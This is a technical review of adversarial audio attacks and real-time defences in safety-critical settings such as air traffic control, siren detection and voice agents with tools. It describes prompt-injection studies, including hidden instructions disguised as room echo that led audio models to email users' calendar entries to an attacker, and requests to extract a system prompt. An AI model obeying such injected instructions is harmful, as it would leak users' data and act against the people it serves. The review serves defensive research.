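# Real-time defence against adversarial audio in safety-critical systems: what limits it and why

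## What is an audio adversarial input, and how does a live system process sound?

Adversarial audio is sound crafted so that a machine misinterprets or obeys it, often while a human listener notices nothing wrong. In the classic case, the attacker adds a small extra signal, called a perturbation, to an ordinary recording. Researchers first studied these attacks mostly on images, where slight changes can make a neural network mislabel a picture, and then found the same weakness in systems that process sound. The danger is greatest where a machine acts on sound while it is still arriving, such as speech recognisers (systems that turn speech into text) on air traffic and maritime radio, siren detectors in cars, and voice agents that can use tools. A defence for these systems has to finish before they act, when the rest of the audio has not yet arrived.

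Two papers were central to the early history of adversarial audio. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Nicholas Carlini and seven co-authors, 2016) describes sounds that people could not interpret but Google's phone assistant recognised as commands, according to the survey *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner altered ordinary recordings almost inaudibly and made a speech recogniser called DeepSpeech transcribe each one as whatever phrase they chose.

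### From microphone to action

A microphone turns changing air pressure into a voltage. For one second of speech, a converter measures that voltage 16,000 times and stores each measurement, or sample, as a number. Software then cuts the samples into short overlapping frames. A frame usually lasts 25 ms (400 samples), and a new one starts every 10 ms (160 samples). *STFT Frontend Mismatch in Pretrained Audio Spectrogram Transformers* (2026) lists these settings for a well-known sound-analysis model, and *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) lists the same ones for a language model that accepts audio. Just under a hundred complete frames fit into the second, and nearly every sample falls inside two or three of them.

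For each frame, the software computes the sound's energy in each of a set of frequency bands, typically 128, and takes the logarithm of each value. These numbers are the spectral features, and a recogniser usually works only from them, not from the waveform. This step keeps the strength of each band but discards the phase, the exact alignment of the waves, to which human hearing is also not very sensitive. Many different waveforms therefore produce the same or nearly the same features. Chen and colleagues consider this an opening for attackers, since a sound can share most of the features of a command and still mean nothing to a person.

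A neural network called an encoder turns the features into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder turns the vectors into text. In Mistral's open speech recogniser, described in *Voxtral Realtime* (2026), the encoder emits one vector for every 20 ms of sound, a further layer merges every four vectors into one, and the decoder takes one step for every 80 ms. At each step the decoder outputs either a piece of a word or a placeholder that means "nothing yet". One second of speech therefore goes from 16,000 samples to 100 frames, then to 50 vectors, then to 12 or 13 decoder steps.

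Speech recognition is simpler with the whole recording, because the end of a sentence often clarifies its beginning. A streaming recogniser has to process sound in short pieces as it arrives, before the utterance is complete. *Chunk-wise Attention Transducers for Fast and Accurate Streaming Speech-to-Text* (2026) explains why these pieces are longer than single frames. In modern networks, a mechanism called attention lets each frame use information from others, and recalculating this for every new frame takes too much computation. Engineers therefore group frames into chunks. Each frame can use information from the other frames in its chunk and from stored results of earlier chunks.

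Those stored results are the system's remembered state. In *Voxtral Realtime*, the encoder can use the past 15 seconds of sound, and the decoder keeps 8,192 past steps of 80 ms each, or about eleven minutes. In *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR*, Banfic, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran Nvidia's Nemotron streaming recogniser on 560 ms chunks with different amounts of history. It got 8.51% of words wrong with 1.12 seconds of history, 7.28% with 5.6 seconds, and 7.07% with the complete recording. Because the system uses this history, a hostile sound from several seconds ago can still affect how it transcribes the present.

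When a chunk boundary cuts a word in two, history does not help, and the system needs look-ahead, which is the amount of later sound it waits for before deciding about the present moment. *Selective Lookahead for Attention-Based Streaming ASR* (Jia, Tamm and Van hamme, 2026) gives the example of a recogniser that would output "IRIS" at the end of one chunk and correct it to "IRISH" once the next chunk arrives. Homophones such as "write" and "right" also need look-ahead, because only the words that follow tell them apart. Look-ahead only postpones the decision until later sound arrives, and the system would receive that sound anyway.

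Waiting for more sound adds delay. *Spiralformer* (2025) describes a typical encoder that processes chunks of 16 frames with 8 frames of look-ahead, each frame covering 40 ms. A sound that arrives at the start of a chunk must wait 640 ms for the chunk to fill and another 320 ms for the look-ahead, so 960 ms can pass before the encoder emits anything for it, even if computation is instant. Jia and colleagues shortened the wait by requesting more sound only where the recogniser's output was uncertain. Their system matched the accuracy of one that always waited for a further chunk, and its median delay was 306 ms instead of 860 ms, counting only the wait for sound.

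Computing time adds to the wait for a chunk of audio to fill. It is usually measured by the real-time factor, which is computing time divided by the duration of the audio. A system keeps up if its factor is below 1. The largest model in the *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report* (2026) needs at most 208 ms for a chunk of 2,000 ms, a factor of 0.104. Some papers, including one by Banfic and colleagues, report the inverse, so higher is better. A low factor prevents a queue from building up but does not make the chunk fill faster. The recogniser that Banfic's group tested on an ordinary processor had a factor of about 0.4, so it waited roughly 0.56 seconds for sound and then computed for 0.23 seconds.

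To avoid delay, many systems show text early and correct it afterwards. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a workflow in which Alibaba's recogniser produces provisional transcripts while the person is talking, may revise them as more sound arrives, and reprocesses the complete utterance when it detects that the speaker has stopped. In *Moonshine v2*, a recogniser for phones and smaller devices (Kudlur, King and colleagues, 2026), the encoder may need up to 320 ms of further sound before its result for a given moment is final, and until then newer results overwrite older ones.

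A transcript that can still be revised does no harm until something depends on it. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, use the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a provisional interpretation becomes stored state, a plan or a request that the system can execute. They distinguish it from the end of speech, which is detected by whether the person seems to have stopped talking, whereas commitment should depend on whether there is enough evidence to act. Many services merge the two. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a detector commits the turn and calls the language model when the user falls silent. A defence that decides before commitment can discard a bad transcript, but after commitment someone has to undo an action, if it can be undone. How long a system can wait before committing differs greatly between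 a cockpit, a car and a telephone agent.

### With a transcript or without one

Engineers call this chain, from sound to text and from text to action, a cascade. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that joins live meetings. One module turns the audio into timed text labelled by speaker, small language models compare the conversation with a document the group has shared, and a fixed rule lets the agent speak only when an error has persisted for at least two detections. Because the stages pass text to one another, a developer can check what each one received and find where a mistake began. But, as Xu and colleagues note, delays add up, errors carry over from one stage to the next, and tone of voice and overlapping talk are lost when speech becomes text.

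An audio language model removes the transcription stage. An encoder converts the sound into vectors, a small connecting layer adapts them, and a language model processes them. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni*, for example, uses 25 vectors per second. Some of these models answer in text, which a separate module converts to speech. Others, which *EVA-Bench* (2026) classes as speech-to-speech, produce audio themselves. Cascades are still widely used, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), because they are modular and fit existing text models, but newer services are moving towards direct audio.

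An attack on a cascade has to come out as words, which a text filter can check, but sound that misleads an audio language model need not correspond to any words. A defender can run a separate recogniser alongside the model to get a transcript, but that recogniser may not respond to a crafted sound as the main model does.

### Four kinds of adversarial audio

An optimised perturbation is a change to a particular recording that an attacker adjusts until the model gives the wanted output. Carlini and Wagner chose ten wrong phrases for each of 100 recordings and made the model output the chosen phrase every time. They fed the files directly into the recogniser, which is easier than attacking it with sound played through the air. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, placed the perturbation where louder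 sounds mask it for the human ear. They kept the 100% success rate on full sentences and confirmed in a listening study that the change was effectively imperceptible.

An input-specific perturbation fits only one recording. A universal perturbation is prepared in advance and works on many inputs that the attacker has not heard, so it is better suited to attacking live speech. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) applied the idea to speech recognisers, and *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) applied it to audio language models.

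An attacker can exploit the microphone hardware by sending commands on ultrasound, which is above the range of human hearing. Imperfections in the microphone's circuitry convert the signal into something the software treats as speech. Chen and colleagues group this attack with those that use laser light or electromagnetic waves for the same purpose. The recogniser correctly transcribes a command that nobody in the room could hear, so a better recogniser would not protect against the attack.

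The fourth kind of adversarial input is an instruction aimed at a language model. It may be plainly audible, such as a sentence spoken in the background of a call, or hidden inside other sound. The attacker exploits the model's readiness to follow instructions regardless of their source. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) tests hidden instructions disguised to resemble natural room echo. It measures how often the attacker's chosen response appears word for word in the output and, separately, how often the model carries out the intended misbehaviour. The four kinds overlap. This attack, for example, uses a perturbation to deliver an instruction, and it does not depend on what the user says.

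Voice cloning is a different deception, which misleads people or speaker-verification systems about who is talking, though the words may be recognised correctly. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of machines that act in the physical world, makes the same distinction between speech recognisers, which convert speech into text, and speaker verifiers, which authenticate a person by voice. An attacker can combine cloning with an adversarial perturbation, but a test for synthetic voices will not catch a perturbation added to a genuine recording.

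### What the attacker knows and wants, and how to measure the result

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters. A grey-box attacker knows some parts, and a black-box attacker knows none and can at most observe outputs. Carlini and Wagner worked in the white-box setting. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, reached 87% success without that knowledge against a model that classifies speech clips. An attacker can also craft the sound on their own model and hope that it works on the target. Researchers have disagreed about how well this works. One survey from the same period concluded that such transfer almost always fails, while Chen and colleagues transferred attacks from DeepSpeech to commercial services, including Microsoft's.

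An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. An attacker may well know the defence without knowing the model, or the reverse. Adaptive attacks are a harder test for a defence, because a filter that stops every existing attack may fail against an attacker who knows it is there.

A targeted attack tries to produce a specific wrong output, while an untargeted attack tries to cause any error. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a targeted attack that turns a patient's plea for medical help into a statement that all is well. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on speech were mostly uninteresting, because turning "sentence" into "sentense" does little for an adversary. That seems right for dictation, but with a radio channel or a siren detector,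 an attacker may only want the system to miss the message or siren.

Researchers usually report the loudness of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of speech energy to perturbation energy. Higher figures mean quieter perturbations. At 20 dB, the perturbation has 1/100 of the speech's energy and, because energy grows with the square of amplitude, about 1/10 of its amplitude. Carlini and Wagner instead compared the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the recording. Their average of −31 dB means the perturbation's peak was about 1/35 of the recording's. Converting that figure into a signal-to-noise ratio requires the waveforms.

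Neither number measures what a person notices. A masked perturbation can be inaudible at a ratio where plain hiss would be obvious. Averaging also hides bursts. If a ten-second recording of steady speech contains a tenth of a second of interference as strong as the speech, the ratio over the whole file is still 20 dB.

The usual measure of the damage an attack does is the word error rate, which Huynh and colleagues write as (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% because insertions have no upper limit. It also gives every word the same weight. If a controller says "climb to flight level one two zero" and the transcript has "one three zero", the error rate is only about 14%, or one word in seven, but the aircraft has the wrong altitude. Studies of targeted attacks therefore report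 the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. They differ on what counts as success, and Carlini and Wagner accepted only a transcript that matched the target phrase exactly.

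## Which safety-critical systems act on live sound, and how much delay can they bear?

Most safety-critical systems that process live sound advise a person, who decides what to do. Software for air traffic control, ship radio and emergency calls usually works this way. It can usually take several seconds, because it only has to leave the person enough time to react. Systems that act without anyone in between, such as a driverless car that detects a siren or a voice agent that can make payments, may have less than a second.

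### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers give pilots instructions by radio, and pilots must repeat the safety-related parts, such as a new altitude, in a readback. The controller checks the readback by ear and can miss mistakes. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues) cites earlier studies in which controllers caught 90% of readback errors between airports, 63% in towers and 50% on approach to an airport. If a pilot repeats the wrong altitude and nobody notices, the aircraft may climb into the path of another.

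Helmke's group built an assistant to catch these errors. A speech recogniser transcribes both speakers, and a set of rules turns each transcript into standard commands, each with an aircraft, an action and a value. The software compares the pilot's commands with the controller's, and a neural network then confirms or rejects each suspected error. In a laboratory test, six Icelandic controllers acted out 76 exchanges, 51 of them with deliberate errors. The assistant caught 42 of the 51 errors, or 82%. It also caught 82% of the 87 errors the researchers had identified in 7.7 hours of recordings from Icelandic air traffic control.

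False alerts were the bigger problem. In the laboratory, 6 of the 48 alerts were wrong. On the real recordings, 145 of 216 were wrong, or about two in three. Helmke's group calls these shares the false alarm rate, but the term usually means the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags. By that measure, the assistant did better on the real recordings, flagging about 7% of the correct exchanges, against 24% in the laboratory. False alerts still outnumbered true ones on the real recordings because only about 4% of the exchanges contained an error.

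Speech recognition errors caused only some of the false alerts. When the researchers gave the assistant perfect transcripts of the real recordings, 58% of its alerts were still wrong. When they also gave it the correct commands, the figure fell to 18%, so most false alerts came from errors in turning words into commands. A controller used to false alerts would have little reason to suspect an attack if adversarial audio caused another.

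These tools are only starting to leave the laboratory. *Better automatic speech recognition for safer air traffic control*, from the EU's research information service CORDIS, describes planned trials with British controllers and a demonstration in Iceland. In May 2026 the German electronics company Rohde & Schwarz (2026) announced CERTIUM AI, a product developed with the German Aerospace Center, where Helmke works. Rohde & Schwarz's product page, *CERTIUM AI*, lists readback error detection among the system's uses. The company tailors the system to each customer and has not named a control centre that uses it.

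American companies are at a similar stage. AVweb's *ForeFlight to Add AI-Powered ATC Transcriptions* reports that two firms were testing software in November 2026 that would show pilots a live transcript of the radio on an iPad. So far they had used recorded audio and released no accuracy figures. AVweb's *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology* describes a tower operator's plan to search transcripts, made with the same AI model, for investigations and training, a use with no real-time deadline.

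Radio speech is hard to transcribe even without an attacker, because it is fast, noisy and spoken in many accents. *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition* (Bagat, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small version of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser on recordings from seven airports. Its word error rate was 63% as released and 23% after training on just over an hour of such speech. Helmke's recognisers, trained on far more local recordings, had error rates of about 3% for controllers and 10% for pilots.

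The time available for a readback check depends on how soon the pilot acts on the instruction. Lutz, Chatterji and Idris, in *Characterization of Response Times based on Voice Communication and Traffic Surveillance Data*, measured pilots' reactions from radio recordings and aircraft tracks. Pilots began the readback 0.6 seconds after the instruction ended, on average. A change of altitude or heading showed up in the track after about 17 seconds, and a change of speed after 25.

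In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to compare the transcripts of an instruction and its readback. With a small model, the check took 3.17 seconds on average and classified 88% of exchanges correctly. A larger, slower model reached 91%. Deng's group allows 1 to 3 seconds for the readback itself, so an alert would come roughly 4 to 6 seconds after the instruction, plus the time for speech recognition.

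The controller then has to notice the alert and speak. *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications* (Krauth, Gaume and colleagues, 2026) reviews simulations in which controllers took 12 to 18 seconds to respond to an automatic conflict alert, and nearly 30 seconds in the slowest 5% of cases. If they took as long over a readback alert, the correction would come 16 to 24 seconds after the instruction, when the aircraft may already be turning or climbing. They would probably respond faster to a readback alert, because they would mostly be repeating an instruction rather than working out a new one. Even so, people account for most of the delay, and a defence that adds one second changes the total only slightly.

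Emergencies leave less time for delay. In *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026) describe a research prototype that compares what people say on the radio with what the aircraft do. They replayed two fatal accidents through it, using data reconstructed from the official reports. Its main warnings came 31 and 29 seconds before the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen. In the 2006 crash of Comair Flight 5191, it flagged the take-off from the wrong runway 19 seconds before impact. If a controller had needed 12 to 18 seconds to respond, the Comair crew would have had 1 to 7 seconds to stop.

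One check in the Comair replay gave a much earlier warning, 77 seconds before the crash, by flagging the take-off clearance for not naming a runway. The rule requiring a runway name was not yet in force in 2006, but the example shows how much time a speech check can gain by catching a problem in the instruction rather than the manoeuvre.

### Ship radio and emergency calls

Coastguards and ports monitor radio channels on which ships report positions, intentions and emergencies. A speech recogniser can give the officer on watch a written record and highlight distress calls. Researchers have built such recognisers, which support the officer's own listening rather than replace it. A wrong digit in a position could send a lifeboat to the wrong place. Large ships take minutes to change course and lifeboats take minutes to launch, so a delay of a few seconds for checking usually matters little.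 An attack on the transcription is still possible, and the section on the attacker's clock describes one.

Emergency call handling has gone further into live use. In Copenhagen, software listened to calls to the emergency number and alerted dispatchers when it suspected a cardiac arrest. On past calls it had recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 44 seconds, about ten seconds sooner than the dispatchers. However, in a randomised trial published in 2021, dispatchers recognised 93% of cardiac arrests with its alerts, compared with 91% without them, a difference that chance could explain. A missed case delays resuscitation, while a false alert leads the dispatcher to ask a few questions. A defence that took two or three seconds would use up part of the software's ten-second lead but would not hold up the dispatcher.

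### Sirens in traffic

A driverless car has to give way to ambulances and fire engines, sometimes before they are in view of its cameras. Its software has to detect whether there is a siren and, ideally, where it is coming from. If the software misses a siren, the car may block an ambulance or collide with it. A false detection may make the car brake or pull over unnecessarily, and following traffic may run into it.

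Sun, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving*, built a siren detector for Baidu's self-driving system. They put two inexpensive microphone units on the roof of a car and trained a neural network on 30 hours of recordings from city driving. It detected about 99% of sirens 10 to 50 metres away and 95% at 90 to 100 metres. The reported latency of 50 milliseconds covers only the computing. The network did best on half a second of sound, out of four window lengths tested, but the software in the car collected 1.5 seconds at a time.

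Sun's group tried the system in test vehicles. *Real-Time Acoustic Perception for Automotive Applications* (Yin, Damiano and colleagues, 2023) describes a joint project by Bosch and KU Leuven to fit this kind of detection onto small, low-power chips. Waymo has gone beyond trials and fitted its commercial robotaxis with outside microphones to detect sirens. A lack of data may be slowing progress elsewhere. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (Greer, Fleig and colleagues, 2026) notes that the large datasets used to develop self-driving cars rarely include sound.

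### Voice agents with tools

Businesses already use voice agents to answer customers' calls. An agent with tools can also look up an account, change a booking or issue a refund. If adversarial audio misleads the agent, it may send money to the wrong person or reveal private data. Some of these actions are hard to reverse.

Here the rhythm of conversation sets the deadline. The gap between one speaker and the next is typically about 200 milliseconds. For telephone networks, the International Telecommunication Union's recommendation G.114 advises keeping the delay in each direction below 150 milliseconds where possible, and treats 400 milliseconds as the upper limit for planning. That guidance covers the delay on a line between two people, not the time a machine takes to reply. But a caller who waits too long may start speaking again or hang up.

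Full-duplex speech models listen and speak at the same time and respond almost as quickly as people do in conversation. In 2024, the French laboratory Kyutai reported a delay of about 200 milliseconds for its model Moshi. Such models are hard to defend because they have no silent pause in which a check could run unnoticed.

### Where the delay comes from

The time between a sound and the machine's response has three parts:

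Total delay = waiting for sound + computing + transmission

The wait covers the window (the stretch of sound the method needs) and any look-ahead. Transmission time includes network delay and, over long distances, the time sound takes to travel through the air.

A low real-time factor shortens only the computing time. For example, a method with a factor of 0.014 needs 8 × 0.014, or about 0.11 seconds, to process an 8-second clip. If it cannot start until the clip is complete, its answer comes 8.11 seconds after the speech began. A processor twice as fast would reduce that to 8.06 seconds.

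How much delay a system can bear depends on when it has to act. The recogniser in Luvini and colleagues' monitor runs about 45 times faster than real time, so it needs roughly 0.11 seconds to process a five-second radio message. It can wait for the whole message without delaying the readback check, which cannot finish until the pilot stops speaking. A car, however, must respond to a siren while it is still sounding.

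The method could instead re-examine the latest 8 seconds of audio every half second. After the first 8 seconds, it would give a verdict on any new sound within about 0.61 seconds, and the repeated computation would take up 22% of the processor's time. However, a hostile sound lasting half a second would make up only a sixteenth of the audio examined, which may be too little to change the verdict.

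Some delay comes from the task itself. If a pilot does not reply, the assistant built by Helmke and colleagues waits a set time, such as 30 seconds, before treating the readback as missing. Faster computing would not shorten this wait, and missing readbacks made up about half the errors in the Icelandic recordings.

### Two worked budgets

This example is a voice agent built as a cascade, with a target of one second between the end of the caller's speech and the start of the reply. The step times below are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a fast system.

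| Step | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Sound travels to the server | 50 |
| Agent waits for enough silence to treat the turn as finished | 300 |
| Recogniser completes the transcript | 100 |
| Language model produces its first words | 300 |
| Speech synthesis produces its first sound | 100 |
| Reply travels to the caller | 50 |
| Total | 900 |
| Left for a defence | 100 |

The one-second target is five times the typical gap between turns in human conversation. The agent would miss an 800-millisecond target even without a defence. The longest delays come from the language model and from the silence the agent waits for to decide that the caller has finished. Shortening that silence would free some time, but the agent would then interrupt callers who pause to think.

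The example for the siren detector is a car approaching a junction at 36 km/h while an ambulance, hidden by buildings, approaches the same junction at 72 km/h from 100 metres away. The ambulance arrives in 5 seconds. The car needs 2.5 seconds to stop under fairly firm braking, which leaves 2.5 seconds to detect the siren and decide to brake. The table uses the computing time that Sun and colleagues reported and assumes that the detector runs every 0.17 seconds, the interval at which they took samples for training.

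| Step | Half-second window (s) | 1.5-second window (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound travels 100 metres | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Window fills | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Longest wait for the next run | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Computing | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.01 | 2.01 |
| Left for a defence | 1.49 | 0.49 |

These totals may be too high, because the network may recognise a siren before it fills the window. The choice of window matters far more than the 50 milliseconds of computing. A simple defence would be to brake only after two further half-second windows confirm the siren. The extra second fits in the first column but not in the second. If the buildings block the sound until the ambulance is 50 metres away, it arrives in 2.5 seconds and the car needs all of that time to brake, which leaves no time for any defence that delays braking.

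### Where to place the check

An in-line check holds each input until the check is complete. Nothing hostile can pass in the meantime, but every input is delayed by the full length of the check. With a 400-millisecond check, the voice agent in the first table would reply after 1.3 seconds. Lutz and colleagues point out that when a remote pilot's voice reaches a shared radio channel late over a satellite link, other pilots may start talking before that pilot can read back the instruction. An in-line filter on radio speech would have the same effect.

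A parallel check runs while the system carries on. In the first table, the language model and speech synthesis need 400 milliseconds after the transcript is complete. A 400-millisecond check that starts at the same moment would finish just as the first sound is ready, so the caller would notice no delay. A check on the audio could start earlier, while the caller is still speaking. However, the language model may send a request to a tool before the check finishes. Readback assistants avoid this risk because they only raise alerts, while the pilot and controller carry on talking.

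A check before each step with consequences, such as a payment, lets the rest of the conversation continue without delay. The agent can say that it is looking up the account, and most callers will accept a pause of a second or two, which gives the defence at least ten times the 100 milliseconds left in the table. But the designer has to decide in advance which steps count as actions, and speech can also do harm, for example if the agent reads out someone else's address. A hostile instruction that does not trigger an action immediately stays in the agent's memory and may influence a later step.

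Designers can combine these placements. The meeting agent built by Oh and colleagues checks in parallel for factual errors and for whether the participants have already corrected them, then applies its fixed rule to both results before it speaks. In live sessions with 23 people, 85% of its interventions came within two turns of the problem. A car cannot wait that long, but it could respond in stages, easing off the accelerator at the first sign of a siren and braking hard only after confirmation. A false siren would then slow the car only slightly, unless the attacker also satisfied the confirmation step.

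### Why the slowest responses matter

A system with a good average delay can still sometimes miss its deadline, so engineers also measure the 99th percentile, the delay that only one response in a hundred exceeds. If 1% of an agent's responses are late and the delays are independent, a call with 20 turns has an 18% chance of at least one late response. Similarly, if each response passes through five components that are each slow 1% of the time, about 5% of responses will include at least one slow step.

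Luvini and colleagues timed language models that turn each radio message into structured data. A small model took a median of 0.3 seconds and at most 1.5. Another model, Gemma, wrote out intermediate reasoning first and took a median of 3.9 seconds, but its slowest response took 134 seconds. At Überlingen, the aircraft collided 36 seconds after the collision-avoidance system told one crew to climb. Gemma's median response time would have fit within those 36 seconds, but its slowest response would have come long after the collision.

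The precision and recall figures imply that the fastest model, a small one, found 8 of the 12 violations in three hours of real traffic, while a larger model found 11 without written reasoning. The larger model took a median of 1.6 seconds and at most 4.9, which might still be acceptable for advice to a controller. In this test, letting it reason first raised its median to 38 seconds and lowered its recall from 92% to 58%.

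Slow responses also matter because the events a monitor is meant to detect are rare. The Icelandic recordings contained 6,720 transmissions and 87 readback errors. A check that ran late on 1% of the transmissions would be late 67 times, nearly as many times as there were errors. Some of those delays could easily fall on an error, especially if long or confusing messages both take longer to process and cause more mistakes.

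An attacker may also be able to choose inputs that slow the check down. Designers therefore need a cut-off time and a rule for what the system does if the check hasn't finished by then. If the system acts without a verdict, the attacker only has to delay the check, not fool it. If it refuses to act, a slow computer will sometimes block ordinary users, and an attacker can block them on purpose.

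## Why is live audio harder to defend than a still image or a text?

Live audio is harder to defend than a still image or a text because the defence has to start with only part of the sound, which has already passed through a room and a microphone and may contain several voices. A filter for photographs or typed messages may also have to answer quickly, but it has the whole input from the start. The effects of the room and microphone, and any overlapping voices, would still be a problem if the system could wait for the rest of the sound. The incomplete input is a result of streaming, and it also affects defences for live video.

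### The number of values is not the reason

A second of speech at the usual 16,000 samples contains about a ninth as many values as the images that today's classifiers often take, which are 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 values. The amount of data therefore doesn't explain why live audio is harder to defend than a still image, although this is a common explanation. Chen and colleagues, for example, argue that image attacks would take far more computation to run on sound, but they compare a second of audio at 8,000 samples with an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the input of LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits.

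How finely a model represents sound may matter more. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* tested its hidden-instruction attack, AudioHijack, on 13 audio language models. The attack caused the intended misbehaviour in over 90% of trials on average, excluding SpeechGPT, where it succeeded in 15% to 42% of trials, depending on the misbehaviour. The researchers attribute the gap to SpeechGPT converting sound into a vocabulary of only 1,000 units, which gives the attacker less room for fine adjustment. Two similar models use more than 16,300 units.

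### Judging a sound before it ends

A filter can check a whole typed message once it is sent, but a spoken request isn't complete until the speaker stops. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that starts with the weather forecast and ends by asking for the agent's system prompt, the developer's private instructions to the model. Halfway through, a filter has received only a question about the weather.

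One detector caught 293 of 300 malicious clips in a test on complete recordings. Two of the seven it missed were ambiguous phrases shorter than two seconds. In live audio, even a long sentence is at first a fragment that short, so a detector's accuracy on complete recordings is a poor guide to its accuracy when a live system has to decide.

Not knowing what sound comes next is a difficulty only for systems that cannot wait, such as siren detectors and agents that respond while the caller is talking. Live video systems face the same difficulty. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) starts from the fact that an attacker cannot see upcoming footage either, and so must prepare a universal perturbation.

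### Acting and remembering

An image can also trigger an action that nobody can undo, such as a car braking for a false road sign. But with speech, people hear the output while the system is still producing it. In the AudioHijack tests, two models sometimes corrected false information that the attack had made them give. A text service could hold back its answer and show only the corrected version, but a caller will already have heard the false one unless the voice agent also delays its answer.

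Asking the user to confirm an action before taking it seems to help. One AudioHijack attack tried to make a model read the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. It succeeded in 95% and 83% of trials on two models, but in 59% on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

Streaming systems also retain information from earlier audio, so a disturbance can affect them after the sound that caused it has ended. AudioHijack altered 15 seconds of longer recordings to make a model behave as if it could not hear them. The attack worked in 97% of trials with one-minute recordings and 58% with ten-minute ones, where the altered section made up 2.5% of the audio. Altering 30 seconds raised the success rate for ten-minute recordings to 89%. These tests used complete files, and a live system that retains information for less time would be less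 exposed.

Video researchers have studied this carry-over in more detail. Self-driving software uses a tracker to follow each object from frame to frame, and the tracker keeps a record of an object for a while after the camera loses it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) reports that an attacker who targets this record needs to disturb two or three frames on average, and sometimes only one. An attacker who fools only the detector, which finds objects in each frame, must do so for at least 60 frames to make an object vanish.

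A system's memory can also help the defender if the attacker hasn't planned for it. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), trackers absorb so many brief errors that an attack on the detector alone may need a success rate above 98% to change the result.

### Quiet is not the same as inaudible

Researchers usually describe an attack on an image by its size, such as the largest change to any pixel, and a small enough change is invisible. Qin and colleagues point out that changes too small to show up in an image's 8-bit brightness values can fool a network. Size is a much poorer guide to whether people can hear a change in audio. Xie, Cullen and colleagues explain in *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) that a perturbation with small changes to each sample may be plainly audible, while speech may completely cover one with larger changes.

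The reason is masking, which Qin's group used to hide its perturbations. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr et al., 2021) describes how it works. Each frequency has a loudness threshold below which people can't hear it even in silence, and this threshold is highest for very low and very high sounds. A loud tone raises the threshold for nearby frequencies while it lasts. For a few hundred milliseconds afterwards, the ear is still recovering and misses quieter sounds at the same frequency. A weaker effect also hides quieter sounds just before the tone starts.

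Audio compression uses a model of human hearing to discard sound that listeners wouldn't miss, as Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) note in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*. Attackers can use the same model to decide where a perturbation will go unheard. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) was an early demonstration. But when Ettenhofer's group made their perturbations harder to hear, the recogniser's output matched the attacker's target phrase less closely.

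The signal-to-noise ratio, a common measure of how much a clip has been altered, matched human hearing poorly in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025). Two hundred volunteers rated how similar 18,000 altered music clips sounded to the originals. The correlation between their ratings and the ratio was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It rose to 0.26 when volunteers instead chose the more similar of two clips. The correlation might have been slightly higher without the alterations that changed pitch or speed, which can sharply lower the ratio even when the clip sounds much the same. Still, a defence that withstands every perturbation above a given ratio may fail against some that nobody would notice, while protecting against others that anyone would.

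Masking can also help the defender. Eisenhofer's group removed the sounds that people cannot hear from each recording, along with frequencies outside the range of speech, and trained a recogniser on the rest. Attackers with full knowledge of the system could still fool it, but their perturbations added 24 dB of noise on average, and 355 listeners could easily tell the altered recordings from ordinary ones. The group found no successful attacks under very aggressive filtering, but this filtering also made the recogniser worse at ordinary speech.

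Forcing an attack to be audible helps only if someone is listening, and a siren detector in a driverless car has no human listener. Masking hides an attack less well from software than from people. AudioHijack does not use it because earlier work had shown that simple filters remove masked perturbations.

### Distortion as cover

Sound changes several times on its way to a recogniser. Walls send back weaker, delayed copies, in a pattern called the room impulse response. The microphone adds noise. A codec, the software that compresses sound for a phone or radio link, discards part of the signal. Pictures also vary with light, distance and angle, but Chen and colleagues consider the loss in transmission much smaller for images, and often negligible. A recogniser has to accept all these versions of a sentence, so a defence that flagged every distortion would flag almost every speaker.

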